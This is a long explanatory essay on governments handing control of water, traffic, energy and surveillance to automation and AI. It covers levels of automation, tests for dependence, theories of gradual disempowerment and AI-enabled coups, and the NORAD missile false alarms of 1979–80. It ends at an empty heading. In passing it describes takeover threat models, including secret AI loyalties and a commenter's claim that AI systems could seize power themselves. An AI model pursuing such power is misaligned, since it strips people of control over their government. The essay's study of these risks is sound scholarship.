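# Government Use of Autonomous AI in Surveillance, Traffic, Energy and Climate Control, and the Risk of Dependence

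## What governments hand over to automated systems, and what dependence means

Governments and the utilities they own or regulate use automated systems for much of their daily work. Software times traffic lights, starts and stops water pumps, helps to balance electricity grids, closes flood barriers and compares faces on camera with faces on police lists. Much of this software follows instructions that engineers wrote out in full. Public bodies are now adding machine-learning software, whose behaviour is learned from data, and AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. How much do these systems decide without a person, and are governments coming to depend on them in ways they could not easily reverse?

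The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something a human used to do. This includes even a motor that turns a valve when somebody presses a button, if a person used to turn the valve by hand. Delegation is a narrower term that means giving a system the power to make a decision that an official or operator used to make, such as whether to turn the valve.

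### One pump, four steps

For example, a town might have a water tank on a hill, which a pump fills and the town drains. If engineers want the water to stay between two and four metres deep, they need a control loop, which repeats the same four steps day and night.

1. Measure: a sensor reads the depth and sends the number to a controller, a small computer beside the pump.
2. Estimate: the controller works out the true depth. Ripples make the reading jump and sensors stick, so it may average several readings or check them against the flow in the outlet pipe.
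3. Choose: the controller compares the estimate with the set points, the values the engineers want. Below two metres the pump should run, above four it should stop.
4. Act: the controller signals an actuator, a device that changes something physical. Here it is the switch on the pump's motor.

The names of the parts come from the *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Operational technology means programmable systems that sense or change the physical world.

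A pump-keeper with a painted gauge and a hand switch could do all four steps: measuring, estimating, choosing and acting. Engineers can automate each step separately. If they add a radio link to the gauge and a remote switch, the keeper can work from an office and still make every decision. If software also does the estimating, the keeper decides based on an estimate that nobody in the office can check by eye. Once the software also does the choosing, the keeper only sets the targets and watches.

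The faster a process runs, the less a person can be involved in controlling it. If the tank holds 600 cubic metres above its safe minimum and the town uses 100 an hour, there are six hours to send someone up the hill after the pump stops. Other control loops leave almost no time. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and notes that humans may be unable to meet such timing reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary. It also holds that most safety-critical operations need human oversight. These two requirements conflict when a dangerous process is also fast.

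Traffic lights illustrate the three ways NIST says a system can run. Lights on a fixed timetable run "open loop", meaning that the settings alone determine the output, so even an empty road gets a green light. Lights with a vehicle detector in the road run "closed loop", because traffic changes what the lights do next. When a police officer waves cars through, the system is in manual mode.

Surveillance usually relies on what NIST calls a monitoring system, in which the sensors are not directly connected to the actuators. A person analyses the readings and sends someone to respond, as when a forced door raises an alarm and guards go to look. A camera network that flags a face works in much the same way, except that software has taken over part of the analysis.

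### Hundreds of pumps, one control room

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems let a few people in one room oversee equipment spread over a region, such as a water company's pumps. Small controllers at each site run the local control loops. A central computer collects their readings at set intervals (NIST's example uses five and sixty seconds), displays them, raises alarms and sends out new set points. Depending on the set-up, an operator may issue a command or the system may act alone. NIST describes a rail version that can stop a train before it enters a flooded section.

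The loops are nested, with the output of an outer loop becoming the target of an inner one. An operator who decides at noon to let the tanks run low until electricity gets cheaper makes a real decision but takes no part in the hundreds of pump starts that follow from it. Anyone who claims that there is "a human in the loop" should therefore specify which loop that person is in.

The arrangement has weak points with or without AI. In an example from NIST, the microwave link that carries a grid's SCADA data fails. Operators can no longer monitor or control the network, a large generating unit goes offline, and the resulting imbalance causes a spreading blackout that affects water treatment and pipelines.

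### What does the choosing

Four kinds of software can carry out the third step, and they differ in how well anyone can predict and check them.

The two-metre, four-metre rule is rule-based automation, meaning software that follows rules or equations written by engineers rather than learned from data. An engineer can read it, list every situation it distinguishes and test each one. The rule can still be a bad one, or fail to cover a case its writer forgot, but an engineer can find the fault by reading it.

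Mathematical optimisation goes a step further. The engineers write down a goal and some limits, and a solver searches for the best plan. For the tank, let u be 1 in each hour t when the pump runs and 0 when it rests. The solver then chooses the 24 values of u that

minimise the sum of p(t) × u(t), while keeping 2 ≤ h(t) ≤ 4, where h(t+1) = h(t) + [q × u(t) − d(t)] / A.

Here p is the cost of running the pump for that hour, h is the depth, q is the volume pumped in an hour, d is the volume the town draws and A is the floor area of the tank. The timetable comes from the calculation rather than from an engineer, and it may look odd. But anyone can check each line against the limits and rerun the calculation with other numbers. Errors in the timetable tend to come from the inputs, especially the forecast of d.

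A learned controller is trained to choose actions, using data or a simulation. A program might run a simulated pump many thousands of times, score each run and adjust the controller's internal numbers to raise the score. The result is a formula that turns readings into actions, often with far too many numbers for an engineer to see why it chose a particular action. Engineers therefore have to test it on many cases and hope that these resemble the ones it will meet in use. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, warns that errors are hard to diagnose and audits hard to carry out. It also warns that models drift, which means they lose accuracy when new data no longer resemble the training data. A new housing estate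 could cause drift by changing the town's morning demand for water.

An AI agent is a system built on a large AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools. An agent told to cut the week's pumping costs might read the tariff, query the maintenance records, draft a schedule and, if it has access, send the new set points. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a change from tools that support decisions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries instead of each step. Agents are harder to predict because engineers usually build randomness into language models, as CISA points out, so the same request can produce different answers, and because each tool an agent can reach adds to the actions it could take. Checks on an agent's outputs can keep it within bounds if somebody has worked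 out what those bounds should be.

Real installations mix these kinds. A learned model may forecast demand for an optimiser, which sends a timetable to a rule-based controller that still stops the pump at four metres, whatever the forecast. A utility can truthfully say that it "uses AI to run its pumps" when the learned part only forecasts tomorrow's demand. According to CISA, operators usually run predictive models near the equipment and use large language models in the business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

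### How much is left to a person

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled vehicles that search for and handle objects under water. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed a scale of levels of automation to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

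The table paraphrases the later, better-known wording of the ten levels, which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, reprints in a paper on aviation. The right-hand column adds newer terms. A person who must approve each action is in the loop, and a person who watches and can intervene is on the loop. People are out of the loop when nobody takes part in time to affect the outcome.

| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
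|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop, doing everything |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop, if the time is long enough to use |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | On the loop only if the person can still undo the action |
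| 8–9 | Acts, and tells the person only on request or when it selects to | Out of the loop, unless someone is watching by other means |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

The fit is loose in the middle of the scale because the time allowed for a veto varies. An operator with ten minutes to veto a flood gate operation has real power, but one with two seconds and forty screens to watch is effectively at level 10. The number of levels is also arbitrary. MITRE mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three, from flying by hand to leaving the autopilot and flight computer engaged for hours.

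A single scale also does not show which part of the work has been automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These match the four steps of the control loop, and each stage can have its own level of automation. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their main criteria for choosing a level are its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

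Face matching shows why the stages matter. The software gathers and analyses every image by itself, then suggests matches for an officer to decide on. Because the officer approves each stop, they count as in the loop. But nobody reviews the thousands of faces the software passed over, so for those people the software has already made the decision, at level 10. The officer's right to reject suggested matches doesn't help find any that the software missed.

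### Three kinds of dependence, and a test for each

A government can use a system without depending on it. A city with smart traffic lights, for example, may lose very little if they fail. This section distinguishes three kinds of dependence, because a government can have one without the others and the remedies differ.

Operational dependence means that staff cannot keep a service at an acceptable level with the automated system switched off. To test for it, staff can switch the system off under safe conditions and time how long the service stays above a minimum agreed on beforehand. The tank might last six hours without any staff, and indefinitely with a keeper on site. NIST recommends that designers allow for a step-by-step retreat from normal operation with full automation, through emergency operation with operators more involved, to manual operation with no automation. A utility that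 has never rehearsed the last step does not know how long its service would stay above the minimum. That step requires a manual fallback, which consists of the staff, skills, equipment and procedures to run the network without the system.

Skill dependence exists when staff can no longer do, or judge, the work that the system does. An agency can test for it by giving the people now on shift one sample of real cases without the system's help and another with some wrong outputs slipped in, then counting how many cases they handle correctly and how many errors they catch. The two abilities can decline separately. CISA warns of both problems under the heading "AI Dependency", saying that operators may miss critical safety information because the AI missed it and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The timed switch-off can hide skill dependence for years if one veteran does all the work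 during the exercise.

Supplier dependence exists when a government cannot replace or change a system without the consent of the company or state that provides it. The test is to attempt one real change, such as setting a different alarm threshold or transferring the system and its data to another contractor, and see whether the government can complete it while the supplier refuses to help. A city could pass the other two tests and fail this one if its engineers know how to time the traffic lights by hand but have no right to alter the program that normally times them.

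Dependence is not bad in itself; towns depend on pumps and are better off for it. It becomes a problem when officials underestimate how dependent they are, or when leaving a system would be so difficult or expensive that they keep one they would no longer choose.

### What AI adds to an old habit

States depended on automation long before they had machine learning. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described how, over fifteen years, automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The description was of control rooms in the 1970s, but it could also be a complaint about AI today. CISA notes that infrastructure engineers have also used statistical models and machine learning for many years.

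A blackout that follows a computer failure does not by itself show dependence on AI. A fair test would compare switching off only the learned parts, while the older rules and the SCADA system keep running, with switching off everything. If the service survives the first shutdown but collapses in the second, it depends on automation and hardly at all on AI. A grid that loses a learned weather forecast but keeps its protective relays could well be such a case.

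There are still reasons to expect AI to make a difference, though evidence must show how far it has done so. It lets governments delegate judgments that nobody managed to write down as rules, such as whether two photographs show the same person. That may also make it harder to return to manual work. Staff can follow a written pumping rule by hand, but if a learned controller fails, they have no rule to follow unless someone kept the old one. An agent might also take over the reading, comparing and passing on of information between systems that clerks and engineers now do. A government that let those posts lapse would have to rebuild several jobs at once if it lost the agent.

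### What the evidence can show

An accident is usually the closest thing to a switch-off test. When a system fails in service, investigators can establish what the staff could do without it, and for how long. Accident reports are an unrepresentative sample, though, because a failure may never be reported if the fallback worked. Experiments on human supervisors partly make up for this. Researchers can assign people to work with or without an automated aid and measure automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the aid misses, despite contrary evidence. But results from an hour in a laboratory may not apply to people who have worked in a control room for ten years.

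Simulations let engineers test a learned controller in conditions too dangerous or too large to create, but they show only what it does in the model. The history of security agencies covers decades, which experiments cannot, though secrecy leaves gaps in the record. Theory can explain why, under certain assumptions, officials might find it hard to take back a task they have delegated, but it can't show that any of them has had this difficulty. Descriptions of systems in use establish what a government has handed over, if they specify who approves what. Many of these descriptions come from the operator or the vendor, and both have an interest in making the system look good.

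Inventories, contracts and laws are the best source on supplier dependence, since they record who owns a system and who may change it. They are weaker evidence of how much AI is in use, partly because statutes define AI and critical infrastructure differently. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US federal reports and often could not tell which kind of AI an entry meant, or whether the system was in use, under consideration or merely thought possible. Many of the uses described in the wider literature existed only in laboratories or other limited settings. In October 2024 they found no explicit example of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and underlies today's agents, in the systems that control physical equipment, although its use for real-time control of energy infrastructure with humans in the loop was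 already under consideration.

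## The theoretical case that dependence grows and is hard to undo

Several researchers argue that once a government hands work to AI, it will keep handing over more and will find it harder every year to take any of it back. In its strongest form, the argument ends with people permanently losing their influence over the state. It has four premises:

1. Governments face steady pressure to delegate more to AI systems.
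2. Delegation wears down the staff and skills needed to do the work by hand.
3. A state that needs fewer people to run it has less reason to serve them.
4. At some point, nobody can reverse the change.

Someone can believe that water companies are losing their manual skills without believing that democracy is in danger, so each premise needs its own support.

### The pressure to delegate

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions that each look sensible, even if no AI system rebels or plots. They expect states to adopt AI because governments fear falling behind rival states and want cheaper administration from software that works all night and applies a new rule the same way everywhere. Rulers may also like AI officials that do not take bribes, build a following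 or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

Hendrycks (2023) centres his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on competition. He borrows an idea from biology, that natural selection acts on anything that meets three conditions: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems are likely to meet all three, partly because companies copy and adapt whatever succeeds. In his hypothetical story, supervisors check an AI system's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the organisation drops the checks to save money. Firms and countries that resist the trend lose out to those that follow it.

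A human reviewer is most useful when conditions change, but after approving 5,000 pump timetables without finding an error, the reviewer can seem like a waste of a salary, and dropping the checks can look reasonable. If the cases were independent, a statistician could be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.06%, but only for conditions like those of the 5,000 cases.

Hendrycks also explains how systems that are hard to remove could accumulate without anyone wanting them to. Suppose an agency has one program that staff can easily switch off and another that they rely on for most of their work. When money is short or something goes wrong, the agency scraps the first and keeps the second. After several rounds of this, most of the remaining programs are hard to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also concludes that AI could become embedded in society in ways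 people cannot reverse, but its discussion draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it adds little independent support.

The competitive argument applies much better to armies and intelligence services, which have rivals, than to most domestic services. A town's water utility has no rival, and residents can't switch to a supplier that automates faster. The pressure on it comes from budgets. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, although he thinks it would have to be global and unprecedented. Domestic services need less coordination, because a national regulator can order every water company to keep its manual checks.

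Adoption may also be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing a method from building an application and getting people to adopt it. They argue that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. In slides on the same work, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Crichton and colleagues found no generative AI in physical control systems, which is consistent with slow adoption, but their review dates from October 2024.

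*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption helps with dependence because it gives a utility years to run the old and new systems side by side. But it doesn't preserve the manual fallback once the utility stops paying for it, so a city that took thirty years to automate its pumps may still be unable to run them by hand.

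### How the fallback wears away

Skills can start to disappear before the software arrives, when firms and workers stop investing in them because they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A utility that expects automated control in three years may stop training operators today. If the project then runs late, the shortage of operators becomes another reason to buy the system.

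In an invented example, a water company has 30 people who can run its pumps by hand. It automates the work and saves £1 million a year. Each year it loses 20% of its remaining manual capacity as people retire, change jobs or forget how, and it replaces none of it. After t years, the capacity left is equivalent to 30 × 0.8^t people. Training one replacement costs £100,000.

| Years since automation | Manual capacity left | Equivalent in staff | Cost of restoring all 30 | Yearly saving from automation |
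|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30 | £0 | £1 million |
| 1 | 80% | 24 | £0.6 million | £1 million |
| 3 | 51% | 15.4 | £1.5 million | £1 million |
| 5 | 33% | 9.8 | £2.0 million | £1 million |
| 10 | 11% | 3.2 | £2.7 million | £1 million |

If it takes 15 people to keep the water flowing by hand, the company becomes operationally dependent shortly after the third year, even though nobody decided that it should and the pumps run as well as before.

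Now suppose the company learns that the system causes £1.3 million of damage a year, so that going back would leave it £300,000 a year better off. One year after automation, going back costs £0.6 million and pays for itself in two years. After five years, it costs £2.0 million and takes almost seven years to pay for itself. A council that faces elections every four years might well go back in year one but put up with the damage in year five, even though the system is equally harmful in both years.

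The result depends on the assumption that nothing refills the pool. The 20% sets only the pace; at 5% a year, it would take thirteen or fourteen years to lose half the capacity, but the direction would be the same. Drills change the direction. If the company spends £300,000 a year on drills and training that restore three people's worth of capacity, then

next year's capacity = 0.8 × this year's capacity + 3.

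Capacity settles towards 15 people's worth, because 20% of 15 is the three that the drills restore. After five years the company has capacity worth about 20 people instead of 10, has never fallen below the 15 it needs, and still keeps £700,000 of the yearly saving. The difficulty is political, because the drills add a cost to every budget but their benefit is visible only when the system fails.

Even without drills, returning never costs more than £3 million, so in this example it is expensive but possible. It would become impossible only if something else went wrong, for example if nobody were left who could teach the work or the network had grown too complicated for any crew to run.

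Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses a similar equation to reach a much stronger conclusion. The setting is a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the habit of favouring visible crises over slow, hidden risks. In Sahoo's account, crises pull experts away from prevention, the weakened institution delegates more to AI, and the extra delegation weakens it further. The equation is

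C(t+1) = C(t) × [1 − 0.08 × D(t) − 0.09 × U(t)],

where C is people's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends, D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates everything loses 17% a year. With these rates, Sahoo finds that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Faster rates bring this down to 8 to 12 years, and slower ones stretch it to 40 or 50.

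Sahoo's equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity can never rise, and any steady amount of delegation eventually pushes it below whatever threshold one picks. The equation therefore guarantees the point of no return that appears in all three scenarios, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the finding is robust. Sahoo also proposes remedies, including protected budgets for prevention and some decisions reserved for human deliberation. The paper reports that capacity recovers when institutions combine them, but the printed equation cannot produce a recovery.

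The evidence behind the numbers is weak. Sahoo's sources for the claim that unused skills fade include a paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". In a test on US federal budgets, spending on prevention falls from $150 billion (86% of all federal spending) in 2007 to $92 billion (52%) in 2024. Those figures imply a total budget of around $175 billion, but the US government spends trillions. The 15-to-20-year figure should therefore carry no weight, though it is still plausible that losing capacity leads to more delegation, which leads to further loss. Experiments on human supervisors are a better source on how fast skills fade.

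A government may also be forced to return to manual work. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, people should expect serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, for example because a pump controller and a flood gate share a radio link. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads before anyone can step in. If a pump fails, for instance, operators have much less time to respond when its tank holds ten minutes of water than when it holds six hours. If Perrow is right, a utility can't assume that it will need its manual fallback only on a quiet day with all its staff on site.

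In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) cite Perrow and studies of linked infrastructure as reasons to investigate how local failures spread. They add that this research does not show that an AI-related cascade would be beyond recovery. If a government uses the same model to run power, water and traffic, a single flaw may stop all three even without a cascade. However, Sienicki and Sienicki note that aviation and nuclear energy have developed standards, regulators and procedures for managing their hazards. Utilities can also reduce some of the coupling through design, for example by building a bigger tank.

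### Would a state that needs its people less also serve them less?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can also weaken a government's political reasons to serve its citizens. Governments serve their citizens partly because elections oblige them to, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped to make states more inclusive, because a state that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. If AI replaces officials, police and soldiers, and produces much of the wealth that the state taxes, the state needs its citizens less, even if the constitution stays the same.

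Their nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Such a government has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Profits from AI could have the same effects as oil revenue.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Kulveit and colleagues take it from earlier scholarship and do not test it. Oil states differ from others in many ways besides their revenue. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil, and perhaps because it still taxes its citizens heavily. Oil states also still need human police, so the comparison covers only a government's reliance on its citizens' taxes. An end to that reliance looks distant. By the figures Kulveit and colleagues give, labour has received about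 60% of US national income for more than a century, and automating a city's traffic lights hardly changes that.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and citizens can no longer understand or influence the result. In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms and may struggle to meet basic needs, because the state treats them as a nuisance or a threat.

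Relative disempowerment is hard to test for because crime figures and satisfaction with public services might improve while it happens. Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations, and treats a decline as a sign of lost capacity. But people would also challenge recommendations less often if the recommendations got better. A fairer test would be to plant some bad decisions and see whether anyone contests them, and whether contesting them changes the outcome.

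Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem rather than solve it, because citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

### When the machines obey

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry more about AI that does exactly what a few people tell it than about AI that slips out of control. According to the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, even dictators need military personnel and civil servants to stay in power. Those people can refuse, delay or leak. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about the security forces, and add that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits them from.

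In its summary of the report, the research organisation Forethought names three dangers: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects the most likely to stage a coup, and thinks one could happen even in an established democracy. These claims assume AI that surpasses the top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

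Simpler software can also remove a chance for officials to refuse an order. A government that wanted to fine everyone at a protest would once have needed hundreds of officers to take names, and some might have refused. With cameras that recognise faces and software that sends out penalties, it needs only a few administrators. Somebody must still arrest people who do not pay, so the software weakens this check on the government but does not remove it.

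Officials' ability to refuse orders was never a very reliable check. Many have carried out terrible orders, and the discretion that lets a police officer spare a protester also lets the officer take a bribe or pick on a minority. Automated enforcement could reduce those abuses. Still, removing officials who sometimes refuse is a loss if nothing replaces them, and a court order does not help much when the only people able to carry it out work for the ruler.

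What governments should do depends on whether the danger comes from rulers or from machines. Engineers who fear runaway machines try to make them more obedient, but this would make an abusive ruler stronger. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would also reduce dependence on any one supplier. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such a coup would also make it much easier for AI systems to seize power themselves, because the ruler has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check.

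### What permanent loss of influence would require

Past automation gives reason to doubt the most pessimistic conclusion. People handed over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic to machines, lost many of the old skills, and on the whole lived better. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder work. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate, but AI may eventually take over that part too. This is a forecast about how broad AI will become. It matters little for a learned controller that only runs pumps, and more for agents that take over the work of whole offices.

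Sienicki and Sienicki's final premise concerns permanent disempowerment, which they define as humanity losing both meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it. Delegation doesn't meet this standard, because people often delegate while keeping the power to change the arrangement. Dependence comes closer but doesn't meet it either. An organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. Even a long failure to recover isn't enough, since recovery might still come later.

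For dependence to become irreversible, the invented water company would have to do more than lose its 30 operators. It would also have to be unable to train new ones, hire from its neighbours or go back to a simpler controller. The legislature would have to be unable to pay for any of this or force the company to do it, and voters would have to be unable to replace the legislature. The other institutions through which people shape their future would have to fail in the same way, and all these failures would have to last. Each one needs its own evidence.

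Control also does not require a person to approve every action. Sienicki and Sienicki mention limits on what a system may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses. The rule that stops the town's pump at four metres is one such limit. When safety depends on a person stepping in, that person needs usable information, enough time, the authority to act and a working way to stop the system.

Dependence could lead to permanent loss with or without a disaster on the way, and Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two routes apart. In simplified notation, let E be a permanent loss, whether through extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment, and let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part. Then

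P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

A blackout caused by a failed controller is only weak evidence about the first term, because it is far smaller than C and people usually recover from it. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the second term, the gradual route. A good safety record is weak evidence about that route, since every system could work as intended while people lost their influence. The most direct evidence would be cases where a government tried to take back a delegated task and could not. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either probability.

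## The historical record of automation in security agencies

By 1980, the United States relied on computers to warn of a missile attack. The warning system had to combine signals from satellites and radars around the world within minutes. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate that the country could not do this without computers and high-speed communications. They added that the computers were not in control, because trained staff judged the data at every step and only they could order a response.

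If the senators were right, a government can depend completely on automation and still make the decision itself. Outsiders can check this claim unusually well for US missile warning, because the government has released many of its own memos, audits and inquiries. The Soviet Union also gave computers a part in nuclear decisions, but its records are much harder to obtain.

### How the warning system divided the work

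The main computers belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile engine, and radars then tracked the missile. Radar does not detect heat, so a hot spot on the ground that caused a false satellite warning would not also appear on radar. Software gathered and analysed the signals, and people interpreted them.

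NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. All three also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD.

When a signal looked doubtful, staff at the four posts discussed it in a conference call. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a second call brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, staff held 3,703 routine first calls and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They went on to a second call four times and never held a third.

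| Date of second call | What the system reported | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile launched from a submarine | A radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Test data had reached the live system |
| 15 March 1980 | A Soviet missile that might reach North America | Soviet forces had launched real missiles for training |
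| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A chip had failed |

The staff had little time, because a missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, an assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to warn him that a missile was coming from off the coast of Oregon. Odom later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. The account comes from *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents.

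The March alarm involved real missiles but went more smoothly. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom wrote that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The call ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

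On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A simulated attack from a software test had reached the live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo kept in a White House file, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), compiled by Odom.

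Within sixty seconds, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. NORAD staff noticed the same after about a minute, and participants in the second conference call dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. Even so, air-defence units launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

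NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force installed a separate $16 million test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress.

Pentagon briefers told reporters that someone had caused the error by loading the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

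### June 1980: a chip that wrote the number two

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them messages around the clock that looked just like real warnings, except that they gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, where nobody could see an attack, because NORAD had no display of the data its own equipment was sending out. SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet soil. Some time later, the Pentagon's screen showed an attack by submarines.

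All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts.

The most visible overreaction came from people following a procedure. The Pentagon's duty officer called the second conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a call also required Pacific Command to prepare its own flying command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of missiles, even a doubtful one. People whose instructions leave them nothing to decide are formally in the loop, but they act much like an automatic rule.

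NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false warning of an attack. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that afternoon, reports that some crews again started their engines. Seven months after the November alarm, staff were still troubleshooting on equipment that could alert the bombers.

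NORAD's engineers changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled warnings, and added a screen that showed what was going out. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. GAO also reports that NORAD's commander now released every outgoing warning; in November, the computers had sent them automatically. This is a small example of a government taking back a decision it had delegated. It could do so because one officer can approve a message in a moment. It still needed the computers to produce the messages, which no number of officers could have done.

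### Why people could overrule the computers

The staff who caught the errors compared what NORAD's computers had sent with data that had come by another route. They could not fall back on manual work, because there was no manual way to spot a missile on the other side of the world. Without the second route, SAC's officers would have had only a telephone and their suspicion that the numbers looked odd, and automation bias might have led them to trust the screen.

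They were also lucky in the kind of error that occurred. If the chip had sent every command post data showing the same steadily growing attack, their only remaining reason for doubt, out of three, would have been that the sensors were reporting no attack. The other posts could not see most of the radar data for themselves.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alarm could have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed. Bruce Blair, another critic, argues that the safeguard of waiting for confirmation became weaker after war planners added the option, in the late 1970s, of launching missiles while an attack was still under way.

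A crew that learns to distrust its computers after several false alarms may also react too slowly to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion after the staff had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. Better training cannot completely remove this risk, because the caution that prevents a mistaken response also delays a necessary one.

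### How close the false alarms came to disaster

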